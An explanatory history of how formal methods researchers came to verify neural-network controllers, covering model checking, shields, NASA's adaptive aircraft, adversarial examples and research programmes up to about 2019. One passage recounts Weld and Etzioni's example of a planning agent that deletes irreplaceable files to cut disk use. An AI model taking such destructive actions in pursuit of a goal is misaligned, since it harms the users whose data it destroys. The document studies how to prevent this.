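# How the formal methods community came to verifying learned controllers

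## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next. Thermostats and car cruise control are examples. A controller works in a loop: sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, the controller turns the measurements into a command, the command changes the state, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call the controlled system the plant and the whole arrangement a feedback loop, or closed loop. In a hand-written controller, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into commands, whereas a learned controller gets its rule from training, either on recorded data or by trial and error. The learned rule usually takes the form of a neural network.

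Researchers in formal methods, a branch of computer science, write down exactly what a system must or must not do and then prove mathematically, mostly with software, that it complies. Many of them now work on learned controllers, which are awkward for the field because nobody wrote the rule they follow or can simply read it off the numbers that training produced. Safety-critical uses call for rigorous guarantees on the behaviour of the closed loop, and Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) observe in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that learned controllers do not come with any.

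### A drone in a grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a drone that delivers parcels among buildings, which is small enough to illustrate most of the definitions. The city is a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and the drone moves one cell at a time. Cells 5A and 5B hold a building. The wind blows from the southwest and can push the drone off course. If the drone tries to fly north from 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it into 5B, where it crashes.

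A model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (north, east, south, west) and, for each state *s* and action *a*, a probability P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) of landing in each state *s′*. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Fixing a policy leaves no choices, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, as defined in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). A Markov chain is a purely random process in which a crash has a definite probability.

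Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, takes an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. Over many trial flights, it shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward. It tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count for more.

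With 36 cells, a policy fits in a table. A real drone with a laser range finder faces too many situations to list, so its designers replace the table with a neural network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network as a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer gives one score for each action, and the drone takes the action with the highest score. Training determines the weights and constants.

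Each step here is easy to follow, but the number of combinations makes the whole network hard to verify. Each ReLU unit is either "on" (it passes its input through) or "off" (it outputs zero), so even a small network with five layers of 20 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conceivable on-off patterns. Most of them cannot occur for any input, but nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

### Writing down what the drone must do

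A policy that maximizes reward can still violate a requirement, such as never crashing. Suppose the drone's designer awards 1 point for a delivery and takes away 10 for a crash. A short route between the buildings ends in a crash twice in a hundred flights, so it earns 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 points on average. A longer route never ends in a crash but loses 0.3 points for the delay, which leaves 0.7. The best policy therefore takes the short route and sometimes crashes. A penalty of 20 would make the longer route score higher, but the designer would need to know the crash rate to choose that penalty. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes this kind of mismatch: formal methods researchers typically state objectives that are either met or not met, while machine learning researchers state costs or rewards.

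A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "the drone never enters a building cell". Because such statements concern behaviour over time, researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) lists the basic ones as always, sometime, next and until. The drone's requirement becomes "always not crashed". Longer requirements combine several operators. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. One line of temporal logic can express all three requirements.

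"Always not crashed" is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could repair. A crash cannot be repaired by anything that happens afterwards. Less obviously, "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because once 30 minutes have passed without an arrival, nothing later can satisfy it. "The drone eventually arrives" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. However long the drone has wandered, it may still arrive, and no finite recording can prove that it won't. Safety properties are attractive in practice because a finite recording is enough to show that a system has violated one.

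### Checking it

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be checked. It outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution in which the property fails.

Model checking does this for systems with finitely many states, using a program that searches all of them. For the drone, the program starts from the launch cell and lists every cell that the drone could reach in one step under the policy, whatever the wind does. It repeats this from each new cell until it finds no more. If no building cell is on the list, the drone in the model cannot crash. If the policy instead sends the drone east from 3A and north from 4A, the search returns the crashing path 3A, 4A, 5B. A probabilistic model checker also computes how likely the bad outcome is. With *p* set at 0.95,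 this one path from 3A has probability 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent, and the tool can compare the total over all crashing paths with a limit set by the user.

The weakness is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, a problem called state explosion. As Clarke and colleagues explain, *n* components with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ states between them. Eleven drones on the 36-cell grid have more than 10¹⁷ possible combinations of positions.

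Liu and colleagues define two terms that describe how far a verifier's answer can be trusted. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Useful verifiers give up completeness for speed. Suppose a network's steering output must stay below 10 degrees and never in fact exceeds 8. A fast method that rounds outwards at every layer might prove only that the output stays below 12, which does not settle the question. An exact method would settle it, but could take a very long time.

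### Why a high test score does not amount to a proof

The usual way to judge a neural network is to run it on many inputs and count the mistakes. Liu and colleagues object that the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so that a large sample can go well and still leave bad inputs untouched. Three ReLU units are enough to show how. Let *x* be a wind reading between 0 and 1, and consider

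[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)] / d.

This expression is zero everywhere except between *a* and *a* + 2*d*, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If a network adds a large multiple of it to the score for "east", the drone steers into the building when the reading is in that interval and flies correctly otherwise. With *d* = 0.00005, the interval covers one ten-thousandth of the range, so ten thousand tests with random readings have about a 37 percent chance of missing it.

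A tester can then correctly report that the drone succeeds at least 99.9 percent of the time, but it would be wrong to conclude that no reading makes the drone turn into the building. At ten decisions a second, a drone makes 36,000 an hour and would hit the sliver three or four times if its readings were spread evenly over the range. They may well not be. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy shapes the situations it later meets, so bad inputs can be much more or less frequent in flight than in the test set. More testing helps, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, conclude that proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs, and that runs without a failure only raise confidence.

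A claim about "all" inputs covers only the set of inputs that someone has specified. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard test problem for verification tools in which a network runs a car's cruise control. When the car ahead brakes suddenly, the network's car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 metres at a speed of 30 metres a second. The requirement covers the next five seconds, for every starting position of the lead car between 90 and 110 metres along the road and every starting speed of that car between 32 and 32.2 metres a second. A proof would cover infinitely many starting points, which no test drive can do. But it would not establish what happens in the sixth second, or behind a lead car that starts at 33 metres a second, and a test drive might reveal a problem in either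 case.

### Where assurance can attach

Assurance means grounds for confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use. For a learned controller, researchers look for those grounds by examining the network alone, the closed loop, or the system while it runs.

Checking the network alone, or in open loop, means proving that every input in some set leads to an acceptable output. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a wheeled robot whose network scores three actions: forward, left and right. The input set is the sensor reading for an obstacle directly ahead, plus every reading within a small margin of noise, and the property is that "forward" never gets the top score. A general-purpose network verifier can check this without a model of the surroundings. But the check doesn't cover anything that happens after the action. The drone policy that goes east from 3A and north from 4A obeys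 the rule "never fly east when the next cell to the east is a building" in both cells. From 3A, it still crashes about once in twenty-one flights by that path alone.

A closed-loop check would catch this, because it covers the network and a model of the plant and its environment. For a physical machine, the model is usually an equation of motion, ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the network's output. The verifier has to show that no trajectory from any permitted starting state ever reaches a bad state. That is much more work, since small errors in the computed bounds accumulate from step to step. The proof also applies only to the model, so a drone with a verified controller can still hit a building that is missing from its map. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the variables needed to model a car in rush-hour traffic.

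Assurance can also come from a component that runs alongside the controller. A monitor compares the actual behaviour with the specification and raises an alarm if it finds a violation, while a shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Neither requires knowledge of the network's internals, so the network can be any size. But an alarm raised only as a crash happens is of little use, and a shield has to predict danger to act earlier, which again requires a model. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure that the drone's vision system has recognised an object correctly, and that no shield can be computed where no safe action exists. A working shield also doesn't show that the underlying policy is good.

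### The research communities

People from several fields work on these problems, and they tend to read different proceedings. Model checking researchers study exhaustive search and its logics, traditionally for circuits, protocols and software. Their main conferences include Computer Aided Verification (CAV) and Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems (TACAS). Researchers in probabilistic verification publish largely in the same places but study models that include chance, using tools such as PRISM and Storm. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, report that their field increasingly overlaps with planning and reinforcement learning, partly because all three use MDPs.

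The hybrid systems community studies machines that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a car that coasts and then brakes. It overlaps with control engineering and meets at Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) and at the ARCH workshop, where developers run their tools on shared closed-loop problems like the cruise control. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers networks in open loop.

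AI planning researchers compute courses of action from a description of the available actions and a goal. They publish at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) and at general AI conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI. Machine learning researchers build the networks and the training methods, and mostly judge them by average performance on test data. Their largest venues are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The fields overlap, and papers on shields have appeared at TACAS, AAAI, AAMAS (a conference on autonomous agents) and NeurIPS. But the same rule for choosing actions is still called a policy, a strategy or a scheduler, depending on the field.

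## What did researchers do about learning systems before 2016?

An early call for provably safe agents came from AI planning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) borrowed a rule from Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They wanted a credible and computationally tractable way to make software obey that rule before anyone released it. In one of their examples, an agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

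Weld and Etzioni expressed part of the idea of harm as two kinds of constraint for a planning agent that did not learn. A "dont-disturb" constraint is a condition that no action may make false, such as "every file either still exists or is on backup tape", and it takes priority over the user's orders. A "restore" constraint, such as "compressed files end up compressed again", applies only once the plan is finished and has lower priority than the user's orders. The planner tests each action against the dont-disturb constraints before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would break one, the planner can add a step that archives the file, or reject the deletion and look for another action. The test takes little computation, but its guarantee holds only if the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable effect. Weld and Etzioni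 also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but judged this computationally intractable.

### Changing a plan without breaking it

The call drew at least two published replies, Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001) and Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). Gordon's paper used model checking and dealt with agents that learn.

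Gordon's agents follow finite-state plans, which are graphs whose arrows, or transitions, carry conditions that determine which actions lead from one state to the next. In the running example, a rover on another planet collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. One requirement is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. Gordon calls this safety property an invariance property. Another requirement is that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something. This is a response property, which no finite recording can refute.

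A designer writes the first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm produces it in simulation by making random changes and keeping the plans that score best. A model checker verifies the plan before the agents go into service, and the designer repairs it if the check fails. In service, an agent adapts its plan one small edit at a time, and the model checker verifies the plan again after each edit. If a later check fails, the counterexample guides the choice of a different edit or a repair. Gordon left the repair method to future work and concentrated on making the repeated checks fast enough for an agent in the field.

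A plan permits a set of infinite action sequences, and a property holds if every permitted sequence satisfies it. Deleting a transition can only remove sequences, so any property that held before still holds and doesn't need to be rechecked. This is true even if the transition lay on the path from a trigger to its required response, because the sequences that used it disappear too. The agent does have to check that some sequence is left, since a plan that permits no sequences satisfies every property. Adding a transition can introduce sequences that violate a property.

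Moving a condition from one transition to another is an intermediate case. If the second transition already leaves the same state, or loops back to it, the edit makes no new action reachable, so invariance properties still hold. Response properties may fail, because the agent may now be able to loop forever. In one of Gordon's examples, every action *a* must eventually be followed by a *d*, but the edited plan permits *b, a, a, a, …*

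| Edit to the plan | Invariance ("never X") | Response ("every X eventually leads to Y") |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Still holds | Still holds |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or to a loop back to that state | Still holds | Needs a new check |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

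These results apply to a single plan. If several agents each edit their own plan and the property concerns all of them together, only the guarantees in the first row still hold.

For the remaining cases, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what an edit could have affected. The experiments combined three random plans of 45 states each into one with 91,125 (45³) states. After an edit that widened a condition, a full check of a response property took 2,870 seconds on average. Gordon's fastest algorithm took six millionths of a second, about half a billion times faster, because it looks only at the labels on the edited transition. It is sound, but half of its answers on plans of this size were false alarms that rejected harmless edits. Gordon argued that an agent could try a long series of edits in less time than one full check would take, which is a reasonable defence if other useful edits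 exist. A more thorough algorithm took 2,424 seconds for the same task, only slightly faster than the full check. For invariance properties after an arbitrary change to a transition, rechecking was about 230 times faster, taking under 0.002 seconds instead of 0.4.

Gordon's method doesn't cover plans that involve chance or deadlines. It also requires the plan to be a graph that the agent edits one transition at a time. A training step in a neural network typically adjusts many weights at once, and no adjustment corresponds to simply removing some behaviour.

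### NASA's adaptive aircraft

NASA wanted neural networks that would keep learning in flight, partly so that a damaged aircraft would remain flyable (Jacklin 2006, in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*). If a rudder jams, a conventional controller still relies on a model of the undamaged aircraft, whereas an adaptive one can adjust. Engineers test-flew such networks on a modified F-15. But Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on verification in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control Systems project, considered these controllers safe to use only if they could be properly verified and validated.

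Closed-loop proof was difficult because it requires a model of the environment, and learning was meant partly for environments that are hard to model. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, list unknown, changing and poorly defined operating environments among the conditions that learning should handle.

In December 2000, 42 invited researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to verify autonomous and adaptive systems. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons (2001) report in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* that 28 of them worked on verification and 14 on autonomous and adaptive systems, and that half of the 42 came from NASA. (RIACS was a research institute at NASA's Ames Research Center.) The nine people in the session on adaptive systems mostly discussed neural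 networks. They observed that engineers use adaptive systems mainly when they have no good model of the plant, so it is hard to say what to verify against. Requirements were difficult to write down, the systems often had no good way to detect when they were outside the range they had learned, and bugs were often difficult to trace to a particular part of the system. For networks that finish learning before use, the group considered black-box testing and statistics the best methods available, although neither gave guarantees. Formal analysis was either intractable or relied on assumptions about the plant that were typically false.

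Networks that continue to learn in use seemed much harder to verify. The group discussed verifying them continually, proving that learning can never leave a safe region, and certifying a whole class of networks regardless of their training data. Gordon's safe edits do the second, but for finite-state plans rather than networks. The group suspected that the problem had no solution as stated, because adaptation takes time and an aircraft may be unsafe for a moment after a part fails. They did not settle whether it would be acceptable to require only that the aircraft be safe again within *T* seconds.

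Visser and Pecheur describe in their slides how engineers at Kennedy Space Center exhaustively checked a model with 10⁵⁵ states for a plant that would make rocket fuel on Mars, so the size of a system was not always the obstacle. People had written that model in a logical language that a program could translate for a model checker. On neural flight control, the slides quote a speaker's opinion that the mathematics of stability "lags years behind demonstrated controllers".

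Certification was a separate problem. Pecheur and colleagues note that most commercial verification products followed the software engineering process, whereas a learning system's behaviour depends more on its training than on its code. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) concluded that neural networks did not fit the existing paradigms of software development and certification. They listed testing on data similar to the training data as one of the few methods in use.

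At least one paper was a partial exception. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (2002) presents a method for fixed networks that replace lookup tables in control systems. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the output can change by at most 2 units per unit of input, and a tester has tried inputs 0.1 apart, then the output for any input in between is within 0.1 of the output for the nearest tested input. The US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a tool based on the method. The networks used polynomials and did not learn in flight, so the method did not help with the damaged aircraft.

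### A proof about three hidden neurons

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) also studied a network that had finished learning, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented at the verification conference CAV. They believed they were the first to investigate formal verification of this kind of machine learning. Su and Bowman's *Symbolic Encoding of Neural Networks using Communicating Automata* had already translated neural networks into automata, with neural controllers in mind.

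Pulina and Tacchella's network uses an industrial robot's six joint angles to predict one coordinate of the position of its hand. It has three hidden neurons. The coordinate lies between −0.35 and 0.35 metres in all 141 training examples, and the specification requires the prediction to stay in that range for every permitted input. The network is good by the usual measure, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres on examples held out of training.

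Each hidden neuron applies the logistic function σ(*r*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No algorithm can settle every question about formulas with such functions, so Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, works with a simplified network:

1. NeVer cuts the horizontal axis into pieces of width *p* and replaces the curve with a box on each piece. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so the curve rises by at most *p*/4 within a piece, and a box of that height contains it. With *p* = 0.5, the piece from 0 to 0.5 gets a box from 0.5 to 0.625, while the curve itself climbs from 0.5 to about 0.622.
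2. The simplified network is a set of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". A solver called HySAT looks for an input for which the boxes permit an output outside the range. If there is none, the real network is safe, because the boxes contain everything it can do.
3. If HySAT finds a small region of such inputs, NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint. An output outside the range is a real violation, and NeVer reports that the network is unsafe.
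4. If the real output is acceptable, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it may exist only because the boxes are too coarse. NeVer divides *p* by 1.1 and starts again.

For the intended range of ±0.35, NeVer found a real violation in about two seconds. Pulina and Tacchella then widened the range until the proof succeeded, at ±0.575, after 11 rounds and six seconds. There was still a violation at ±0.55, so the network could predict a position more than 20 centimetres outside the intended range, even though its typical error was only 2.4 centimetres.

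More precise checks took much longer, however. To check a range of ±0.65 for a network with three hidden neurons, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with *p* = 0.5, 30 seconds with *p* = 0.05, and about 27 hours with *p* = 0.005.

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to repair the network. They reasoned that a weak spot in the simplified network might also be one in the real network. They added one of these inputs to the training data, with the correct answer from a robot simulator, and after retraining they could prove a range of ±0.4. Adding a second input brought it to ±0.355. Adding random inputs instead gave ranges between ±0.47 and ±0.6 in the first round and between ±0.4 and ±0.56 in the second. Since a simulator is not always available, the automatic version uses the network's own output as the answer, and it reached ±0.45. These results are good evidence that the counterexamples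 are informative, but they come from one small network, and there was no theory to explain them. Retraining could also leave NeVer unable to prove a range it had proved before, so Pulina and Tacchella had no equivalent of Gordon's edits that are known in advance to be safe.

### Verifying the decision-maker instead

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster judged that systems run by neural networks were too opaque to analyse easily, so they split the system into layers. A "rational agent" at the top makes the important choices, while the layer below, which may contain neural networks, handles continuous control such as flying to the chosen destination. The agent is a symbolic program with explicit beliefs (stored statements about the world), goals and plans. Its choices depend on simple signals, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, so a model checker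 can examine the program's behaviour under every combination of incoming signals.

The proofs concern what the agent chooses given its beliefs. For an unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues translated a rule of the air into the logical statement that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. For a satellite, they proved that once the agent believes the satellite has left its path, the agent will form the intention to return. They could not prove that the satellite stays on its path, because something outside the agent's control may knock it off. The method also found mistakes. For example, one failed proof exposed a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

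If a neural network fails to detect an oncoming aircraft, though, the agent flies straight on and still satisfies the specification. Fisher and colleagues accept this. Safety analyses assume that a human pilot acts well on the information available, and they treat the agent the same way, leaving the accuracy of its beliefs to a separate analysis. They had not considered learning in any detail. Under their scheme, a learned controller in the lower layer would be checked by mathematical analysis and testing in simulation, roughly the methods the Asilomar group had found inadequate.

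### Why little followed

None of these researchers studied why the subject grew so slowly, but one likely reason is that the results did not build on each other. Pulina and Tacchella cite Gordon's work as close to theirs but unsuitable, because Gordon's plans have discrete states and their network has continuous inputs and no states. Their own method would have had to scale up enormously to matter to machine learning researchers. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, points out that a beginners' tutorial of the time trained a network with 784 inputs on 60,000 examples. The repair method retrains the network repeatedly, which is impractical when a single training run takes days.

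The post's author also questions whether the property was worth proving, since an engineer who needs an output between −0.35 and 0.35 can add a line of code that clips anything outside that range. This is a fair objection to the robot arm example, although a clipped prediction can still be wrong. For networks that classify images, the author could not say what a safe output would be.

Demand was probably weak as well. Pulina and Tacchella note that, with some exceptions, neural networks appeared only in systems at the lowest safety levels, because nobody could assure their safety in more critical ones. That left few industrial users to pay for better methods. The research communities also knew little about each other's problems. At Asilomar, the session on complex systems had 14 verification researchers and two NASA researchers from outside that field, and one participant complained that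 the group had spent the whole time justifying formal methods to those two. The group asked NASA for example systems to try its techniques on. Pecheur and colleagues also cite a separate workshop at Ames, where formal methods researchers estimated that a solution was at least 20 years away.

Work in neighbouring fields continued. Planning researchers used model checking to construct plans, and control engineers developed supervisors and the Simplex architecture, which keeps a trusted backup controller ready. In 2014 and 2015, several groups combined learning with temporal logic. But practitioners who wanted to verify a neural network had few new methods to use. In October 2015, *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a Foretellix blog post by a verification practitioner, found no really good way to verify machine learning systems. For a good summary of the main methods, it referred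 readers to the survey that Taylor and colleagues had published twelve years earlier.

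## Why did formal methods and machine learning researchers start working together?

In the mid-2010s, neural networks became good enough that engineers wanted to use them in cars and aircraft, while researchers were discovering how easy the networks were to fool. This gave formal methods researchers properties worth proving and people who wanted the proofs, both of which Pulina and Tacchella had lacked when they verified their robot arm network in 2010.

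### Adversarial examples

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change how a network classified an image by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified the same images, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so a single bad training run could not explain the problem.

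This helped with a difficulty that had held verification back. As Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out, image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. The network should see what a person sees, and nobody can write that down. Adversarial examples suggested a more modest requirement, now usually called local robustness. Suppose a network assigns image *x* to class *t*. In its most common form, the requirement is:

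for every image *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε at each pixel *i*, the network also assigns *x′* to class *t*.

The user chooses ε, the largest permitted change to any one pixel. Testing cannot cover all the permitted images. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and even if each could only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there would be 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, versions of it.

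Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues considered only image changes made in small steps, which gave them a finite set of images. They searched this set exhaustively, layer by layer, with an automatic logic solver, and tried the method on networks that classify digits, traffic signs, and photographs in 1,000 classes. The search is certain to find a misclassification among the permitted changes, if one exists, as long as the steps are fine enough that no misclassification lies between them.

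However, local robustness is a weak property. It doesn't require *t* to be the right answer, so a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it. It also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so proving it for a thousand images of stop signs doesn't prove it for another.

### Networks that steer

Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered neural network as the policy. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists two-player games among the tasks at which deep networks outperformed people. The success of such policies gave formal methods researchers a reason to study the closed loop.

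Reinforcement learning also gave formal methods researchers test problems. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the ARCH workshop's first competition category for neural network controllers, held in 2019. One of the five problems came from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning exercises. In it, the network must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The other four networks were trained using model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly uses a model of the machine to plan its next few moves. So at that stage, reinforcement learning may have mattered more as a reason to expect learned controllers than as a source of them.

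Verifiers found a much more suitable problem in aviation than in photographs. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, recommends manoeuvres by looking up the situation in a table of scores. The tables for horizontal manoeuvres alone take up several gigabytes, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). That is too much for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that small neural networks trained to imitate the table performed as well as the original in simulation.

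These networks take a few numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's relative position and heading, and engineers can state sensible requirements for them. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rate "strong left" or "strong right" as the worst option. The networks became a standard test case for verifiers, beginning with the early verifier Reluplex. But they were originally used to save memory, and the 2026 proposal would do that without a network, by using binary decision diagrams, a data structure that formal methods researchers have long used to verify circuits.

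Cars were harder to verify, because a car's network may have to interpret camera images. AI researchers were asking for help with them too. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called it desirable for self-driving cars to be verifiable where possible, and pointed to seL4, an operating system kernel that its developers had mathematically checked against a formal specification. It also suggested that it may be more practical to verify that a system acts correctly given what it knows than to model the real world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had made the same compromise in 2013.

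### A programme for verified AI

In July 2016 Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley published a research programme for verifying systems that learn. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and all three are hard to obtain for such systems. The original version of the programme names five challenges and proposes a principle for addressing each.

| Challenge | Why it is hard | Proposed principle |
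|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | A model that allows for everything other drivers might do produces too many false alarms | Have the system identify the assumptions it relies on and monitor them as it runs |
| Writing the specification | Nobody can define "pedestrian" in logic | Specify the behaviour of the whole system |
| Modelling the learner | The network is huge and may keep changing | Verify a simplified version, and build learners that explain their predictions |
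| Generating training and test data | Useful examples must be varied but still realistic | Generate random examples under formal constraints |
| Scaling up | The systems mix continuous motion, switching and chance | Build tools that check at run time, give numerical answers and use learning themselves |

For the environment, Seshia and colleagues imagine a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object. The car also tracks nearby vehicles, their speeds and their drivers' apparent intentions. The designers look for an assumption about these things that would guarantee the distance, and the car continuously checks that the assumption holds. Ideally the assumption would be as weak as possible, so that it rarely fails, but it also has to be quick to check and simple enough to explain to an operator. Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

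To generate data, they proposed control improvisation, which produces random examples that must obey a hard constraint, such as having no cars inside buildings in a road scene. The examples should also resemble real ones to a specified degree, and they must be varied enough to meet a stated randomness requirement.

The advice on specifications conflicts with the approach of Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who reduce the safety of a decision to the correct behaviour of the learned component. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone needs an exact specification of that component. A car that briefly mistakes a distant signpost for a pedestrian violates local robustness but may still keep its distance from everything, while one that robustly mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost may pass the robustness check and hit someone. Their argument about the goal is convincing, but checking the whole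 system requires the environment model that they consider so difficult. This difficulty probably helps explain why, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observed in 2019, much work already existed on networks in isolation while the closed loop remained a key challenge.

Seshia and colleagues later combined data generation and scaling into a single challenge, and added another: designing systems that are correct by construction. They expected this to be difficult or impossible for autonomous driving, and recommended combining design-time checks with monitoring and a trusted backup controller. By 2022 they had expanded the programme to three principles per challenge and released software tools based on it. They said nobody had yet achieved provably safe deep reinforcement learning from sensors to actions.

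### A week at Dagstuhl

In August 2017, Seshia, Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause and Xiaojin Zhu brought researchers from the two fields together for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*, their account of the seminar, notes that both communities had long histories but had "rarely intersected". Machine learning researchers generalised from data, which they treated as partial and possibly noisy observations, while formal methods researchers deduced consequences from models.

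About 40 people attended, roughly as many as at the Asilomar workshop in 2000. This time the organisers planned for the two groups' unfamiliarity with each other. Each group received a tutorial on the other's field to establish a common vocabulary. At meals, every table had about equal numbers from both groups, and the seating changed at random for each meal. The organisers also tried to include speakers from both groups in each session.

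The two fields had much more to discuss than whether a network was safe. Three of the nine session topics directly concerned the safety of learned systems: safe learning-based control, adversarial analysis and repair, and deep learning with verification and synthesis. The others were probabilistic programming, probabilistic program analysis, teaching and oracle-guided synthesis, inductive synthesis, machine learning for theorem proving and optimisation, and explainable machine learning. A joint session with a neighbouring seminar dealt with floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic computers use) in machine learning programs.

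The organisers judged the seminar a success. One participant reported starting a new research project as a direct result, and a group planned joint workshops at both communities' conferences. This evidence is modest and comes from the organisers themselves, but joint venues did follow.

### Money, meetings and a common format

Eleven days before the seminar opened, DARPA (2017), the US military's research agency, announced a programme called Assured Autonomy. Existing safety standards mostly assumed that a human was involved and that a system would stop learning once it was in use. One alternative was to show that an autonomous vehicle has no more accidents than a human driver, but DARPA noted that this could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation reduced the number of trials but gave little confidence about rare disasters. The agency wanted tools that would provide evidence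 that a system meets explicit goals and update that evidence as the system changed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* lists four areas of work: design, monitoring and control, "dynamic assurance", and a platform for integration and experiments. In March 2018 SAIL (2018), a verification group at Imperial College London, announced a grant from the programme. European money was also available, and in June 2019 Marta Kwiatkowska advertised research posts on a European Research Council project at Oxford through vnn-list, a mailing list that the neural network verification community had started that April.

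The literature was growing quickly by then. The survey by Huang, Kroening and colleagues reviews 202 papers, most of them published after 2017. It includes work on testing, attacks and explanation, and covers only a selection of papers, so the total does not measure how much formal methods researchers published.

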